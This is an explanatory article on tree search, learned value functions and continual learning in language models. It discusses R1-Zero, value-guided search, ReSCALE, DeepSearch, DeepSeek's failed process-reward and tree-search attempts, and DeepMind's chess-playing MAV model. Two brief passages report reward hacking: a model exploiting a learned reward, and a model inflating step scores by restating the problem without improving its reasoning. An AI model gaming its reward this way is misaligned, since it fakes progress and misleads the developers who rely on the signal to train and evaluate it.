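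Value functions may still be useful for language models. When DeepSeek compared PPO with GRPO on mathematics problems, PPO did much worse with its parameter λ at the usual 0.95, but nearly matched GRPO with λ at 1. At λ = 1, PPO scores each token by the reward the answer actually received and uses the value function only as a baseline. The poor results at 0.95 may therefore reflect bad value estimates, and better ones might help. DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search without success, as the next section discusses.

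### What R1-Zero learned

DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to a pretrained model, without showing it examples of good reasoning. DeepSeek prompted the model to reason and then answer, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct and in the right format. In each training step, the model generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions, so over 10,400 steps it made about 5.3 million attempts. That is close to the 4.9 million games AlphaGo Zero played in its first run.

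R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. Sampling several answers and taking the most common one raised it to 86.7 percent. The chains of thought grew steadily longer, although the reward did not depend on length, and the model more often checked its work and tried other approaches. R1-Zero showed that a reward for final answers can be enough to produce these behaviors, and AI companies have since taken the method much further.

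At one point in training, the word "wait" suddenly became more common where the model was reconsidering its work. DeepSeek calls this an "aha moment" and gives an example in which the model has to solve √(a − √(a + x)) = x. It squares both sides twice and reaches

x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0

Then the model writes "Wait, wait", returns to the original equation and squares both sides again. This is real backtracking, but the steps DeepSeek prints afterwards repeat the earlier ones. The equation has degree four in x, but it becomes easy when treated as a quadratic in a, because the quadratic formula then gives a = x² + x + 1 or a = x² − x. Treating it this way simplifies the problem much as a new concept would, but a model can write "wait" and start again without changing how it views the equation.

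R1-Zero also had its pretraining to build on when it developed its habits. *DeepSeek-R1* notes that the pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. It suggests that pretraining enabled the model to produce plausible attempts, from which reinforcement learning could select the good ones. Researchers disagree about whether such selection adds new abilities, and a later section examines their experiments. The human-sounding reasoning of R1, the later release, is even weaker evidence, because DeepSeek had people and a language model rewrite some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a conversational first-person style and then trained R1 on it.

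Backtracking can also appear without written reasoning. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) examines a model with 3.5 billion weights that does its intermediate computation in internal vectors. On four-choice questions, the model considered several options, settled on one that superficially resembled the question, and then abandoned it when it was wrong. Neither the model's design nor its training objective required it to backtrack. The paper suggests that chain-of-thought models may search in a similar way, but it tested only one model on 260 artificial questions.

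Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's training because it was too hard to tell whether they were correct. For tasks such as writing, DeepSeek relied on data from human annotators and ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps, because a model trained for longer against a learned reward may find ways to exploit that reward. This matters for new concepts because their usefulness is usually harder to check than a numerical answer.

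### New concepts in the context

Over its whole training run, R1-Zero resembles AlphaGo Zero. It develops habits during training, such as checking a result, and these stay in its weights and change what it writes next. After training, the weights are fixed, so any new concept can only be stored in the text.

Suppose a model has to decide whether dominoes can exactly cover various shapes cut from a chessboard. After several failures, it writes that every domino covers one black and one white square, and it calls a shape "balanced" if it has equal numbers of black and white squares. It can then reject any unbalanced shape without trying to place dominoes. If the model worked this out itself, the word "balanced" meets all three conditions within that attempt.

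A language model has probably read this puzzle many times, so it may have recalled the idea. That makes the first condition the hardest to test. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay on how models might learn after deployment, suggests that learning from context probably recombines what a model already represents rather than building anything fundamentally new. But a recombination can be very useful. "Balanced" combines two familiar ideas, counting and color, and removes most of the search. Mathematicians also define new terms using old ones.

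An explanation of a failure can also be a useful unit. *CORE* (2026) presents a search method that records which decisions caused a failure and which did not. The search can then return directly to a decision that contributed to the failure and never try the bad combination again. A plan with ten decisions and ten options for each has ten billion possible combinations. If a plan fails only because the options chosen at decisions two and seven conflict, recording that conflict rules out a hundred million of them.

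With two small language models, CORE solved more problems on a set of five tasks than Tree of Thoughts, in which an outside program searches over steps the model suggests. It also needed fewer calls to the program that checks the results. Under the three conditions, the recorded clash is a new unit that the search keeps and uses, but it is narrow because a clash between two decisions in one problem is usually irrelevant to the next. CORE also relies on a search algorithm and a checker outside the model, so its results support the value of written explanations more than the claim that a language model needs no help.

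### Keeping a concept after the context ends

When a language model's context ends, the model loses any concept that exists only there. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but can't form new ones. A context of 128,000 tokens can hold the equivalent of a 300-page book, but nothing in it changes the weights, so every new conversation starts from the same point.

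AI companies have built memory aids for language models that resemble the diaries people with amnesia use. Coding agents load a file of project notes at the start of each session and can open folders of instructions for particular tasks. When a context fills up, a process called compaction condenses hours of work into a few thousand tokens. Another method, Context-Folding, trains the model to work on a subtask separately and keep only a short summary of it, which cuts the active context it needs to about a tenth.

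Such notes can meet all three conditions. In the discussion under *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, the critic who defends chain of thought gives the example of a model that writes down where to look first the next time it meets a certain kind of bug. The model discovers the rule while it works and saves it in a file, and a later session looks in a different place first because of it. But notes are subject to the utility problem, and compaction adds another risk, because it selects what to keep without knowing what will matter later and may drop a definition that a future problem needs.

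Byrnes's argument that a model could not understand its own notes on an unfamiliar field also applies to saved files. The argument is much weaker for notes about a bug, a lemma or a trick, where the reader has to understand only one new idea at a time.

Further training could move a concept from the notes into the weights. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which a model gathers or generates data, selects the useful part, trains on it and then produces better answers, while an automatic evaluation guides the next round. A model that finds a useful lemma after a long search could then learn to propose it early in later searches. STaR did something like this on a small scale with Countdown. But Yang and colleagues say most research still works on single stages, and they present the complete loop as a goal.

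The essay on continual learning also describes two designs from Google researchers that update a model's weights as it processes text. Titans adds a small memory network that updates itself when the input is surprising. After fine-tuning, it stayed above 90 percent accuracy on a test that requires combining facts scattered through a million tokens. Hope has several blocks of weights that update at different speeds. The researchers gave models material on two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. With ordinary in-context learning, the second language largely displaced the first. A version with three levels of memory kept almost all of its original performance.

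These results are about remembering what the model has read, so they don't show that it can form concepts missing from the text. Companies also serve many users at once with one shared set of weights, and they would lose much of that efficiency if each user's copy changed during use. Titans and Hope also alter the network design, so they would count as new architectures on some definitions. People on both sides of this debate could therefore welcome a language model with Titans' memory and disagree only about whether to still call it a language model.

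### Whether a new paradigm would take long

Scott Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, argues that even if general reasoning needs a new paradigm, this is a poor reason to expect a long delay before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. He asks how large the missing step would be and how often the field has taken steps of that size. His list of landmarks includes the multi-layer perceptron (1967), modern deep learning (2010), the transformer (2017), chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) and chain-of-thought reasoning (2024).

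Alexander then uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something *a* years old will last about another *a* years. In its usual mathematical form, the chance that it ends within the next *t* years is *t* / (*a* + *t*). Transformers are nine years old, so this gives a 50 percent chance of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25 percent chance within three, since 3 / (9 + 3) = 0.25. For an advance as large as deep learning, which is sixteen years old, the chance reaches 25 percent after a little over five years. Alexander notes that people who think language models are enough expect AGI in about the same time, three to five years.

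He also expects a new paradigm to spread quickly. Most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and companies already have the computing power. As long as scaling works, they have little reason to risk a new approach. If it stopped working, he expects a few months of confusion while companies tried existing proposals, after which progress would resume where it left off.

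The estimate is based on very little information. The same formula applied in 2018, when the transformer was a year old, would have given even odds of an equally important advance by 2019. The gaps in Alexander's list are also very uneven, with 43 years between the multi-layer perceptron and modern deep learning but only seven between deep learning and the transformer. He argues that the growing number of AI researchers should make the next gap shorter than the law predicts. He may be right, but the forecast then depends on a judgement about research as well as the law.

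A more serious problem is that the field could make a major advance that still doesn't let models learn new concepts after training. The transformer was a major advance, but it did not give models this ability. If general reasoning depends on it, what matters is the chance that a new paradigm both arrives and provides the ability. That chance must be lower than 25 percent over the same period, unless there is some reason to expect a new paradigm to provide it.

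But the missing step could be a much smaller advance than the transformer. Chain-of-thought reasoning is only two years old on Alexander's list, and the formula gives a 25 percent chance of an advance that size within eight months. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a debate about how soon AGI will arrive, one participant says the release of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, persuaded him that companies can change methods when the old ones yield diminishing returns. The debate also covers whether AI can originate ideas at all, and he says that talking to certain skeptics pushes his median estimate for superintelligence from years to decades.

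Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the podcast on which Jang appeared, argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that current models lack abilities they would need to be broadly useful in the economy, but he still expects AGI within a decade or two. At the optimistic end, Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports a prediction that the field would find a satisfying solution to continual learning in 2026.

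Alexander's claim about speed assumes that one of the available proposals will work when a company scales it up. Titans is the kind of proposal he has in mind, and its largest reported test used a model with 760 million weights. DeepSeek-V3, the basis for R1, has 671 billion, almost 900 times as many. Computing power would let a company test Titans at that size quickly, but the method might still fail.

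## Adding tree search and a learned value function to a language model

A company can make a language model search as AlphaZero does by using the model as the policy, training a second network as the value function, and writing an ordinary program to run the search. The model doesn't have to learn to search in its chain of thought, and no new kind of network is needed. Researchers have built systems like this since 2023. These systems have improved small models' results on mathematics problems, but by far less than search improved AlphaGo Zero.

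### Turning text into a search tree

The rules of a game determine AlphaZero's states and actions, but with text, researchers have to choose them. In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) make a typical choice. The state is the text so far, and an action, or step, is a piece of text that ends in a line break. Taking a step appends it to the state, so the program can always compute the next state, as in chess. The program samples a few possible next steps from the language model and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. A value network then scores each new state.

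The shape of the search tree depends heavily on the length of a step. If every token is a step, the model may have 100,000 choices at each point, and a chain of thought can be more than 10,000 levels deep. If every line is a step, the tree is much shallower, but a line of 20 tokens has 10¹⁰⁰ possible versions. A Go program can list every legal move, but a search over lines can consider only the few that the model proposes.

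Researchers also have to decide what the score should measure. A process reward model usually estimates whether a step is correct, while a value function estimates whether the attempt will succeed. These estimates can differ, because a model may rewrite an equation in an equivalent form that brings it no closer to the answer, or make an arithmetic slip, correct it two lines later and still reach the right answer. Search needs an estimate of the chance of success, but people find it easier to label correctness.

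Any search also has to beat simpler ways of using the same computation. In majority voting, the model answers a question many times and the program returns the most common answer. Best-of-N returns the attempt that a scorer rates highest. Weighted majority voting adds up the scores of the attempts that reach each answer and returns the answer with the highest total. Suppose three attempts give 12, with scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, and two give 15, with scores of 0.8 and 0.7. Majority voting returns 12, but weighted majority voting returns 15 because its total is 1.5, compared with 0.7 for 12.

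These methods compare attempts only after they are complete, but a search can discard bad ones earlier. Suppose a solution has four stages and the model gets each one right one time in five. A complete attempt succeeds with probability 0.2⁴ = 0.0016, so 64 attempts have only about a 10 percent chance of including a success. With a perfect value function, the program could sample 64 versions of the first stage, keep a good one, and repeat this for each later stage. It would generate the same amount of text and almost always solve the problem. But if the value function picks a good version only half the time, the chance of getting through all four stages is about 6 percent, which is lower than with 64 separate attempts.

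### From Tree of Thoughts to learned step scores

Tree of Thoughts, introduced by Yao and colleagues in 2023, uses the language model both to generate possible steps and to rate them. In the Game of 24, one of its tasks, the player combines four numbers to make 24. Given 5, 6, 7 and 8, the model might generate 5 + 7 = 12, which leaves 6, 8 and 12, or 7 × 8 = 56, which leaves 5, 6 and 56. The program then prompts the model to rate how likely each set of numbers is to reach 24. The first set can reach it, because 12 − 8 = 4 and 4 × 6 = 24, but the second cannot. The program drops the steps with poor ratings and extends the others.

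This requires no extra training, but a model that makes a mistake in its reasoning may repeat it when rating that reasoning. Judging half a proof is also much harder than judging three numbers.

Other researchers therefore trained separate process reward models. They got the labels from human annotators, from other language models, or by having a model finish the solution several times from each step and counting the successes. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, point out that these labels take a lot of work to produce for long chains of thought. A response from a DeepSeek reasoning model typically contains hundreds of line breaks. If each line is a step, labeling a 300-line response with eight completions per line takes 2,400 completions.

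ReST-MCTS* (2024) gets its training labels from tree search. It builds a tree of solution steps, checks the final answers against known ones, and works backwards to estimate how much each step helped to reach a correct answer. These estimates train a value model for single steps, and the correct solutions train the policy. Both models then guide the next round of search. This is close to AlphaZero's training loop, but it uses known answers to the training problems instead of game results.

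According to Wang and colleagues, earlier work on step-by-step search tested only models with short chains of thought, on fairly easy problems. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens and often change direction, which makes their steps harder to separate and their partial solutions harder to judge.

### Value-guided search

Wang and colleagues avoid defining steps by training a value model that can score a partial solution ending at any token. The only training signal is whether the final answer was right.

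To collect the data, they had several models write solutions to mathematics problems with known answers. They cut each solution at random points, favouring early ones because outcomes are hardest to predict there. A single fixed model then finished the solution from each cut. This model had 1.5 billion weights, and DeepSeek had trained it on responses from R1. A program labelled each result as correct, incorrect or incomplete (meaning the model reached its length limit). The final dataset contained 2.5 million reasoning traces.

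Several models generated the openings, so the value model learned from a wide variety of partial solutions. Because a single model generated all the endings, the score represents that model's chance of succeeding from a given partial solution.

The value model has the same design as the model that finished the solutions. The researchers replaced the layer that predicts the next token with a small classifier, which gives a probability for each of the three labels. For a partial solution s whose completion got label k, training reduces

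loss = − log p(k | s)

The value of a partial solution is the probability the classifier assigns to "correct". If 30 percent of completions from similar partial solutions succeed, the average loss is lowest when that probability is 0.3. AlphaZero's value function learns in much the same way from the results of games.

At each step of the search, the language model writes two candidate blocks of text, the value model scores both, and the program continues from the higher-scoring one. The program runs several such searches in parallel, then chooses among the finished answers by a vote that weights each answer by its final value.

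Wang and colleagues tested three sizes of DeepSeek model on four mathematics contests, two from AIME and two from the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). In the table, the budget is the number of generations allowed per problem, and accuracy is in percent.

| Model | Budget | Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2024 | HMMT 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion weights | 64 | Value-guided search | 86.7 | 59.6 | 46.7 | 51.1 | 61.0 |
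| 14 billion weights | 64 | Majority voting | 80.6 | 67.0 | 40.6 | 50.1 | 59.6 |
| 7 billion weights | 128 | Value-guided search | 82.2 | 59.4 | 42.8 | 41.1 | 56.4 |
| 7 billion weights | 128 | Majority voting | 77.1 | 56.5 | 34.7 | 33.8 | 50.5 |
| 1.5 billion weights | 256 | Value-guided search | 72.0 | 46.7 | 31.4 | 32.8 | 45.7 |
| 1.5 billion weights | 256 | Majority voting | 71.0 | 38.9 | 24.4 | 24.3 | 39.7 |

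At a budget of 64, the search gained only 1.4 points on average. On AIME 2024 it solved about two more of the 30 problems than majority voting, and on AIME 2025 about two fewer. For the smaller models the gain was about 6 points. The same value model guided all three sizes, although it had learned only from completions by the smallest. Wang and colleagues suspect that the reasoning of the largest model differs too much from that training data. Their remedy is to train a new value model on completions from a stronger model. AlphaZero does this continually by training its value function on recent games.

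With the smallest model, more than half of the improvement over majority voting came from using the value model to score finished answers, without any search. Majority voting averaged 39.7 percent accuracy. Weighting the votes by the value model's scores raised this to 43.2 percent, and adding search raised it to 45.7 percent. The search also depended on the value model, since accuracy fell when the program chose the intermediate blocks at random.

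Even so, a better scorer could have helped solve many more problems. In 256 separate attempts per problem, the smallest model got at least one right answer on 63.9 percent of the problems, 18 percentage points above the search's average. For many problems, then, the model could write a correct solution that the system failed to find or recognize. In one of the paper's examples, a block with a serious algebra mistake got a value of 0.337, higher than some blocks with more obvious mistakes. The value model seems to have trouble detecting errors in otherwise fluent reasoning.

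Existing process reward models did worse. Two of them, each with 7 billion parameters, averaged 40.2 and 41.6 percent when they guided the same search, barely better than majority voting. They had been trained on short solutions, which probably did not prepare them for long chains of thought.

Accuracy was highest with blocks of 4,096 tokens and declined with smaller ones. Answers under value-guided search averaged 11,219 tokens, or about three blocks, whereas AlphaGo Zero searched at every move. Scoring the text more often gives the program more chances to correct the model, but also more chances to follow a bad estimate. Long blocks leave most decisions to the model, which can try an idea and abandon it within a single block. The external search worked best when most of the searching happened in the chain of thought, which supports the view that the model should learn to search for itself.

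Some of the gain may also have come from dropping attempts that were going to run out of tokens, rather than from better reasoning. As many as half of the smallest model's ordinary attempts reached the limit of about 16,000 tokens, often before they produced an answer. The value model had learned to predict this outcome, and the search cut the average length by 12 percent.

After Wang and colleagues trained the small model further with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, value-guided search still improved its results.

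### DeepSeek's two failed attempts

DeepSeek tried process reward models and tree search early in its work on R1, but used neither in the final method. *DeepSeek-R1* explains why, and cautions that these failures do not mean the methods can't produce good reasoning models.

When DeepSeek tried process reward models, it found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether an intermediate step was correct. Automatic labels were often unsatisfactory, and human labelling was too slow to scale up. When the scores served as rewards in training, the model could also learn to raise them without improving its reasoning. For instance, a model rewarded for each correct step can restate the problem in ten different ways, all of them correct. DeepSeek could have retrained the scorer to prevent this, but that would have taken more computation and complicated the training. It found process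 reward models useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but not useful enough in large-scale reinforcement learning to justify the added computation and complexity.

For tree search, DeepSeek prompted the model to mark its reasoning steps with tags and used a pretrained value model to guide the search. It then trained both the policy and the value model on the answers the search found, and repeated the cycle.

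One difficulty was that text has far more possible continuations than chess. DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend each node, but the search could then get stuck on a line of reasoning that was better than similar ones but not the best overall. Suppose a proof needs a step that has a 2 percent chance of appearing in any one sample. Eight samples have a 15 percent chance of including it, and 24 have a 38 percent chance. If none of the samples includes the step, searching further below that node won't make up for it.

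The value model was also hard to train. It guides every step of the search, so its errors affect everything the search produces. AlphaGo kept improving because its value model kept improving, and DeepSeek could not reproduce this with text.

Value-guided search shows that a useful value model for long chains of thought is possible. This doesn't contradict DeepSeek, which agrees that search with a pretrained value model can improve answers but could not get AlphaGo Zero's repeated cycle of search and training to work. Wang and colleagues didn't test that cycle, since they trained their value model once and never trained the language model on the results of the search.

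Choosing better among R1's answers would also have helped little on AIME 2024. A single answer was right 79.8 percent of the time, and majority voting raised this to 86.7 percent. At least one of 64 attempts was right on 90 percent of the problems. The test has 30 problems, so a perfect scorer choosing from the 64 attempts would have solved about one more than majority voting did. Search has more room to help on problems that R1 rarely solves.

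### Visit counts in open-ended text

Jang gave another explanation on the Dwarkesh Podcast in May 2026. The bonus in AlphaZero's selection rule depends on visit counts, which are informative in Go because the search keeps returning to the same moves. He said a language model will most likely never sample the same next thought twice.

Suppose the program samples 100 continuations of a proof and all of them differ. After one visit to each, √N is 10 and, with c = 1, the bonus for each is P × 10 / 2 = 5P. The visit counts are equal, so the choice between branches depends only on P and a single value estimate for each branch, with no later visits to correct a bad estimate.

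AlphaZero also uses the visit counts to choose its final move and to set the training target for its policy. If 100 branches have one visit each, the final choice is random. The training target gives each branch 1 percent, so the policy would learn only to repeat what it had already sampled.

Jang also suspects that the rule is too greedy for language and might favour obvious thoughts that are correct but don't solve the problem. He expects forward search to work better in mathematics, where one can back up and see which paths look good, than in something like a business negotiation. Formal proof, where DeepMind's AlphaProof uses search, is an especially favourable case. He thinks looking ahead could return in reasoning models in some other form, but considers the question unsettled.

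A program can avoid the visit-count problem by sampling a short list of candidates once and treating them as the only legal moves. It can then return to each candidate any number of times. However, the list may not include the step that the solution needs, a drawback that DeepSeek also ran into.

### When more search gives worse answers

Ugadiarov and colleagues found a different problem in a system that does use such lists. Wan and colleagues had adapted AlphaZero's search to text in 2024 and reported good results with small computation budgets. Ugadiarov and colleagues ran this search with more computation on the Game of 24 and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, using Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta with 7 billion weights. They also tested their own modified search, ReSCALE. The table gives average accuracy in percent over several settings for each budget.

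| Task | Method | Small budget | Medium budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | AlphaZero-style search | 56.0 | 56.7 | 53.6 |
| GSM8K | ReSCALE | 55.1 | 57.9 | 58.4 |
| Game of 24 | AlphaZero-style search | 74.4 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| Game of 24 | ReSCALE | 71.6 | 83.4 | 85.3 |

On GSM8K, the AlphaZero-style search with the large budget of 16,000 to 18,000 tokens per problem did no better than picking the best of 32 separate answers, which scored 53.4 percent and used about 3,500 tokens.

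The researchers examined the search trees behind wrong answers and found that most visits had gone to a few steps. Larger search budgets made this imbalance worse. The program then chose the most visited step, even if a better one had received few visits.

This is almost the opposite of the problem in Jang's example, where the visits are spread so thinly that the counts are useless. Here the visits concentrate on a few branches because the short list of candidates lets the search return to the same step repeatedly.

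Errors in the value network may explain why the extra visits don't help. A Go program that overrates a move can search further ahead and often reach positions that are easier to evaluate. But if a value network for text gives a fluent mistake a high score, it may also overrate the text that follows from that mistake. The branch then keeps a high average however often the search visits it.

ReSCALE changes how the program divides its visits at the root. For each candidate a, it starts with

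score = g + log p(a)

where p(a) is the candidate's probability and g is a random number from a Gumbel distribution. Taking the candidates with the highest scores is equivalent to drawing them at random according to their probabilities, without picking any of them twice.

The program then uses sequential halving, which works like a knockout tournament. With eight candidates and 24 rounds of search, for example, it gives each candidate one round and drops the worst four. It gives the remaining four two rounds each and drops two more. The last two get four rounds each, and the program picks the better one. This schedule prevents any candidate from using most of the rounds before the others have been tried.

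After each stage, the program ranks the candidates by

g + log p(a) + (50 + m) × v

where v is the average value found after the candidate and m is the largest number of visits to any candidate. With m = 10, an advantage of 0.1 in value adds 6 to the score. That is enough to outweigh a 400-fold difference in probability, since e⁶ is about 403. Once the search has some evidence, its value estimates therefore count for much more than the model's first preferences.

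In a separate test on GSM8K, ReSCALE scored 60.1 percent. Removing sequential halving lowered the score by 4.7 points, and removing the Gumbel noise lowered it by 1.7. The language model and value network stayed the same, so the way the program divided its visits caused much of the loss in accuracy.

ReSCALE stops accuracy from declining as the search budget grows, but it doesn't clearly raise the best result. On the Game of 24, the best setting of the AlphaZero-style search scored 86.7 percent with a small budget, while ReSCALE's best was 85.9 percent. ReSCALE's advantage is that it needs less careful tuning when there is plenty of computation. The test used a model that does not write long chains of thought, so it is unclear whether ReSCALE would help one that does, such as R1. R1 scores 97.3 percent on MATH-500, a harder set of problems than GSM8K, without outside search.

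### Tree search during training

*DeepSearch* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) adds tree search to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It uses the search only during training, and the trained model answers in a single chain of thought.

For each training problem, the model proposes several next steps and extends them until it reaches answers or a depth limit. A program then checks the results. If none is correct, the program picks the wrong solution that the model wrote with the least uncertainty, and training makes that solution less likely.

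The program passes the result back to the earlier steps. Step i on a path of l steps gets a share of

max(i / l, 0.1)

of the final score, which is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. On a ten-step path to a correct answer, the first step gets 0.1, the fifth gets 0.5 and the last gets 1. A step that has led to a correct answer keeps a positive score even if other paths through it fail.

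Unlike GRPO's advantages, these scores can differ between the steps of one solution. But they follow a fixed formula and are not learned estimates of what each step contributed. A decisive idea in the first line gets a tenth as much credit as the final calculation. It can get equal credit only if several correct paths pass through it.

DeepSearch has no learned value function, so it avoids the difficulty that DeepSeek had in training one. It can do without one because its training problems come with known answers, which determine whether a solution scores +1 or −1. Solutions to a new problem can't be scored this way because the answer isn't known.

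Wu and colleagues also changed how the search chooses where to continue. DeepSearch compares all the open ends of the tree at once, whereas AlphaZero works down from the root in every round. DeepSearch ranks the open ends mainly by the average score of the step before each one, with a small bonus for depth. In a test on very hard problems, this method cut the number of rounds from 210 to 188. The program still uses visit counts to compare steps that share a parent.

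The starting model had 1.5 billion weights and had already had 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning. It averaged 61.70 percent on six mathematics tests. Fifty more steps with DeepSearch raised the average to 62.95 percent and took 330 GPU hours. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached 61.78 percent with about the same number of GPU hours, 62.08 percent with 789, and 62.02 percent with 1,883.

The most informative comparison is at equal compute, where tree search scores 1.17 points higher than ordinary training, which has almost stopped helping by then. DeepSearch's 330 GPU hours come on top of the 24,000 it took to train its starting model, which weakens Wu and colleagues' claim that DeepSearch is 72 times as efficient as that training.

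The details of the method mattered more than using a tree. The first version of DeepSearch made the model worse, lowering its average to 60.27 percent. A new rule for passing scores back raised the average to 61.38 percent, the largest single improvement. Giving each step its own score, instead of the final result, added about half a point. Changing how training scaled the scores added about as much, and the new way of choosing where to continue added 0.63 points. Differences this small may be partly due to chance.

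DeepSearch and ReSCALE both differ from the experiment that failed at DeepSeek. ReSCALE leaves the language model unchanged, and DeepSearch does not train a value model alongside the policy. Both also used small models, and size can change the outcome. DeepSeek's first attempts at pure reinforcement learning, on models with 7 and 16 billion weights, produced no meaningful improvement on AIME. The method began to work only when DeepSeek moved to models with 32 billion weights or more. Gains or failures at 1.5 billion weights are therefore weak evidence about a model of R1's size.

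### Search without new abstractions

None of these searches forms a new unit, so they fail the three conditions set out at the start. Value-guided search chooses between blocks the language model has written, and ReSCALE divides its visits among lines the model has proposed. Each value or visit count applies to one partial solution and is of no use on the next problem.

A branch may still contain a new idea. In the domino puzzle from the previous section, the language model might come up with the idea of a "balanced" shape in one branch. If the value model scores this branch highly, the search continues from it, and the language model can use the idea in everything it writes there. The idea still comes from the language model, since the search only keeps the branch that contains it.

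In another branch, the model may still be trying to place dominoes one at a time. It can't use the discovery because each branch has only its own text in context. A single long chain of thought doesn't have this limitation. The long blocks in value-guided search reduce the problem by giving the model room to try several ideas in a row. The conflicts that CORE records reduce it further because they can rule out other branches.

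DeepSearch changes the model's weights, so over a training run it might produce new features or habits, as AlphaGo Zero's training did. Wu and colleagues measured accuracy, which could rise either because the model learned a new concept or because it used an old one more often. Their program also stores correct solutions and trains the model on them again later, but it reuses each solution only for the problem it solved.

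Choosing better among the model's existing proposals can still solve problems that the model almost never solves alone. In the four-stage example, a solution that the model would find about once in 600 attempts became almost certain. If a problem needs only an unusual combination of familiar steps, a good value function may be enough.

A problem is much harder if its solution depends on an idea to which the language model assigns almost no probability. Searching longer over the model's proposals is unlikely to produce the idea. Even if the idea did appear, the value model, trained on attempts without it, might score its first clumsy use as a mistake.

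## Board games and formal proofs, where the combination works

Search and learned value functions work best where exact rules apply. In a board game or a formal proof, a program has access to the exact state, can reject an invalid step immediately, and can determine with certainty when an attempt has succeeded. None of this is possible with ordinary text, which explains much of the trouble described in the previous section.

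When states are exact, as in a formal system, a program can compare them and merge branches that reach the same state. A search over text treats "Let n be even" and "suppose that 2 divides n" as separate branches because the strings differ, and it splits its visits between them.

Rules that define which steps are valid stop errors from spreading. A chess program can't move a bishop like a knight, but a false line in a chain of thought stays in the text and may affect everything after it.

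The proof checker's certain verdict matters most for training. Unlike a program that compares final answers, the checker doesn't need a known answer, only the statement to be proved, and it rejects any argument with a gap. A system can therefore learn from problems that nobody has solved, though it still needs a value function to judge unfinished attempts.

### A language model that plays board games

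*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) describes a DeepMind language model that plays chess, Chess960 (chess with shuffled starting positions), Connect Four and Hex (a game of connecting opposite sides of a board). The model, called the multi-action-value model (MAV), has 2.7 billion weights and the same design as Google's Gemini models. Its training data contained only games, so it can't hold a conversation.

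Given a position and a move as text, MAV writes out the new position, lists the legal moves with a value for each, and names the best one. It therefore serves as the policy, the value function and a world model (a learned model that predicts the result of an action). AlphaZero instead relied on a separate program for the rules.

The values are chances of winning. For chess, the researchers had Stockfish analyse each position, usually for one second, and converted its score into a probability:

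chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 × s))

Here s is the player's advantage in hundredths of a pawn. A lead of one pawn gives 59 percent, and a lead of three pawns gives 75 percent.

For each move, MAV divides the chance of winning, from 0 to 100 percent, into 64 ranges and predicts a probability for each range. It can therefore give a risky sacrifice a wider estimate than a safe move. Its chess rating is 2,923 Elo when it plays the move with the highest average over these ranges, and 2,875 when it uses only the most likely range for each move. In a level position, many moves will most likely lead to a draw, and only the average shows which of them has the best winning chances.

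MAV chose a legal move in 99.9 percent of chess puzzle positions and in 99.6 percent of randomly generated boards that would never occur in normal play. It can't have relied on memorised positions, since hardly any position between moves 20 and 50 of its test games had appeared in its training data.

### Search outside and inside the model

The researchers first built external search, an AlphaZero-style tree search around MAV. A program keeps the tree and the visit counts, while MAV supplies the new positions, legal moves and values. If MAV's output is malformed, the program gives that branch a value of minus infinity, so the search avoids it. This check would not catch a wrong position in the correct format.

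| Rounds of search per move | Estimated chess Elo | Average time per move |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,923 | – |
| 100 | 2,988 | 40 seconds |
| 250 | 3,088 | 114 seconds |
| 500 | 3,131 | 187 seconds |
| 1,000 | 3,157 | 378 seconds |
| 2,000 | 3,209 | 729 seconds |

Stockfish at its strongest setting scored 3,474. The ratings use a scale for fast chess, and MAV was too slow for that at twelve minutes per move, so the differences between the rows are more reliable than the ratings.

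Between 100 and 2,000 rounds, each doubling added about 50 points on average. But the AlphaZero-style search on school word problems became less accurate at its largest budget. More search helped MAV in all four games. In Hex, though, an ordinary program had to supply the rules because MAV had not learned them well enough.

In the second method, internal search, MAV does the search itself by writing it out, as the small model in *Stream of Search* did for Countdown. Schultz and colleagues built trees of good moves up to three levels deep, used Stockfish to value the positions, and turned the trees into text. They then trained MAV further on a mixture of these searches and its original data. The prompt sets how many moves to consider and how far ahead to look. In a single response, MAV writes the positions and their values, passes the best values back up the tree, and chooses a move.

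In one example, MAV at first ranked a move to d6 highest. After writing out what followed from its top three moves, it switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move. In a sample of 5,980 positions, it produced a tree of the requested shape 99.6 percent of the time.

MAV also got stronger as its internal search trees grew, but the largest setting tested covered only four moves and four replies to each, or 20 positions. External search with 2,000 rounds can examine 100 times as many. In internal search, the model has to write every position into its context, and the researchers left the largest trees out of the training data because they did not fit. The advantage of internal search is that it needs only one response from the model, whereas external search needs up to one per round.

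MAV is good evidence that a language model can learn accurate values and carry out a search in text when it has a good source of values to learn from. Stockfish provided MAV with 54.3 billion move values for 3.1 billion chess positions. No program can rate the steps of a conversation or a business plan in this way, and Schultz and colleagues call the design of value functions for general conversation an open question.

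### How AlphaProof searches for a proof

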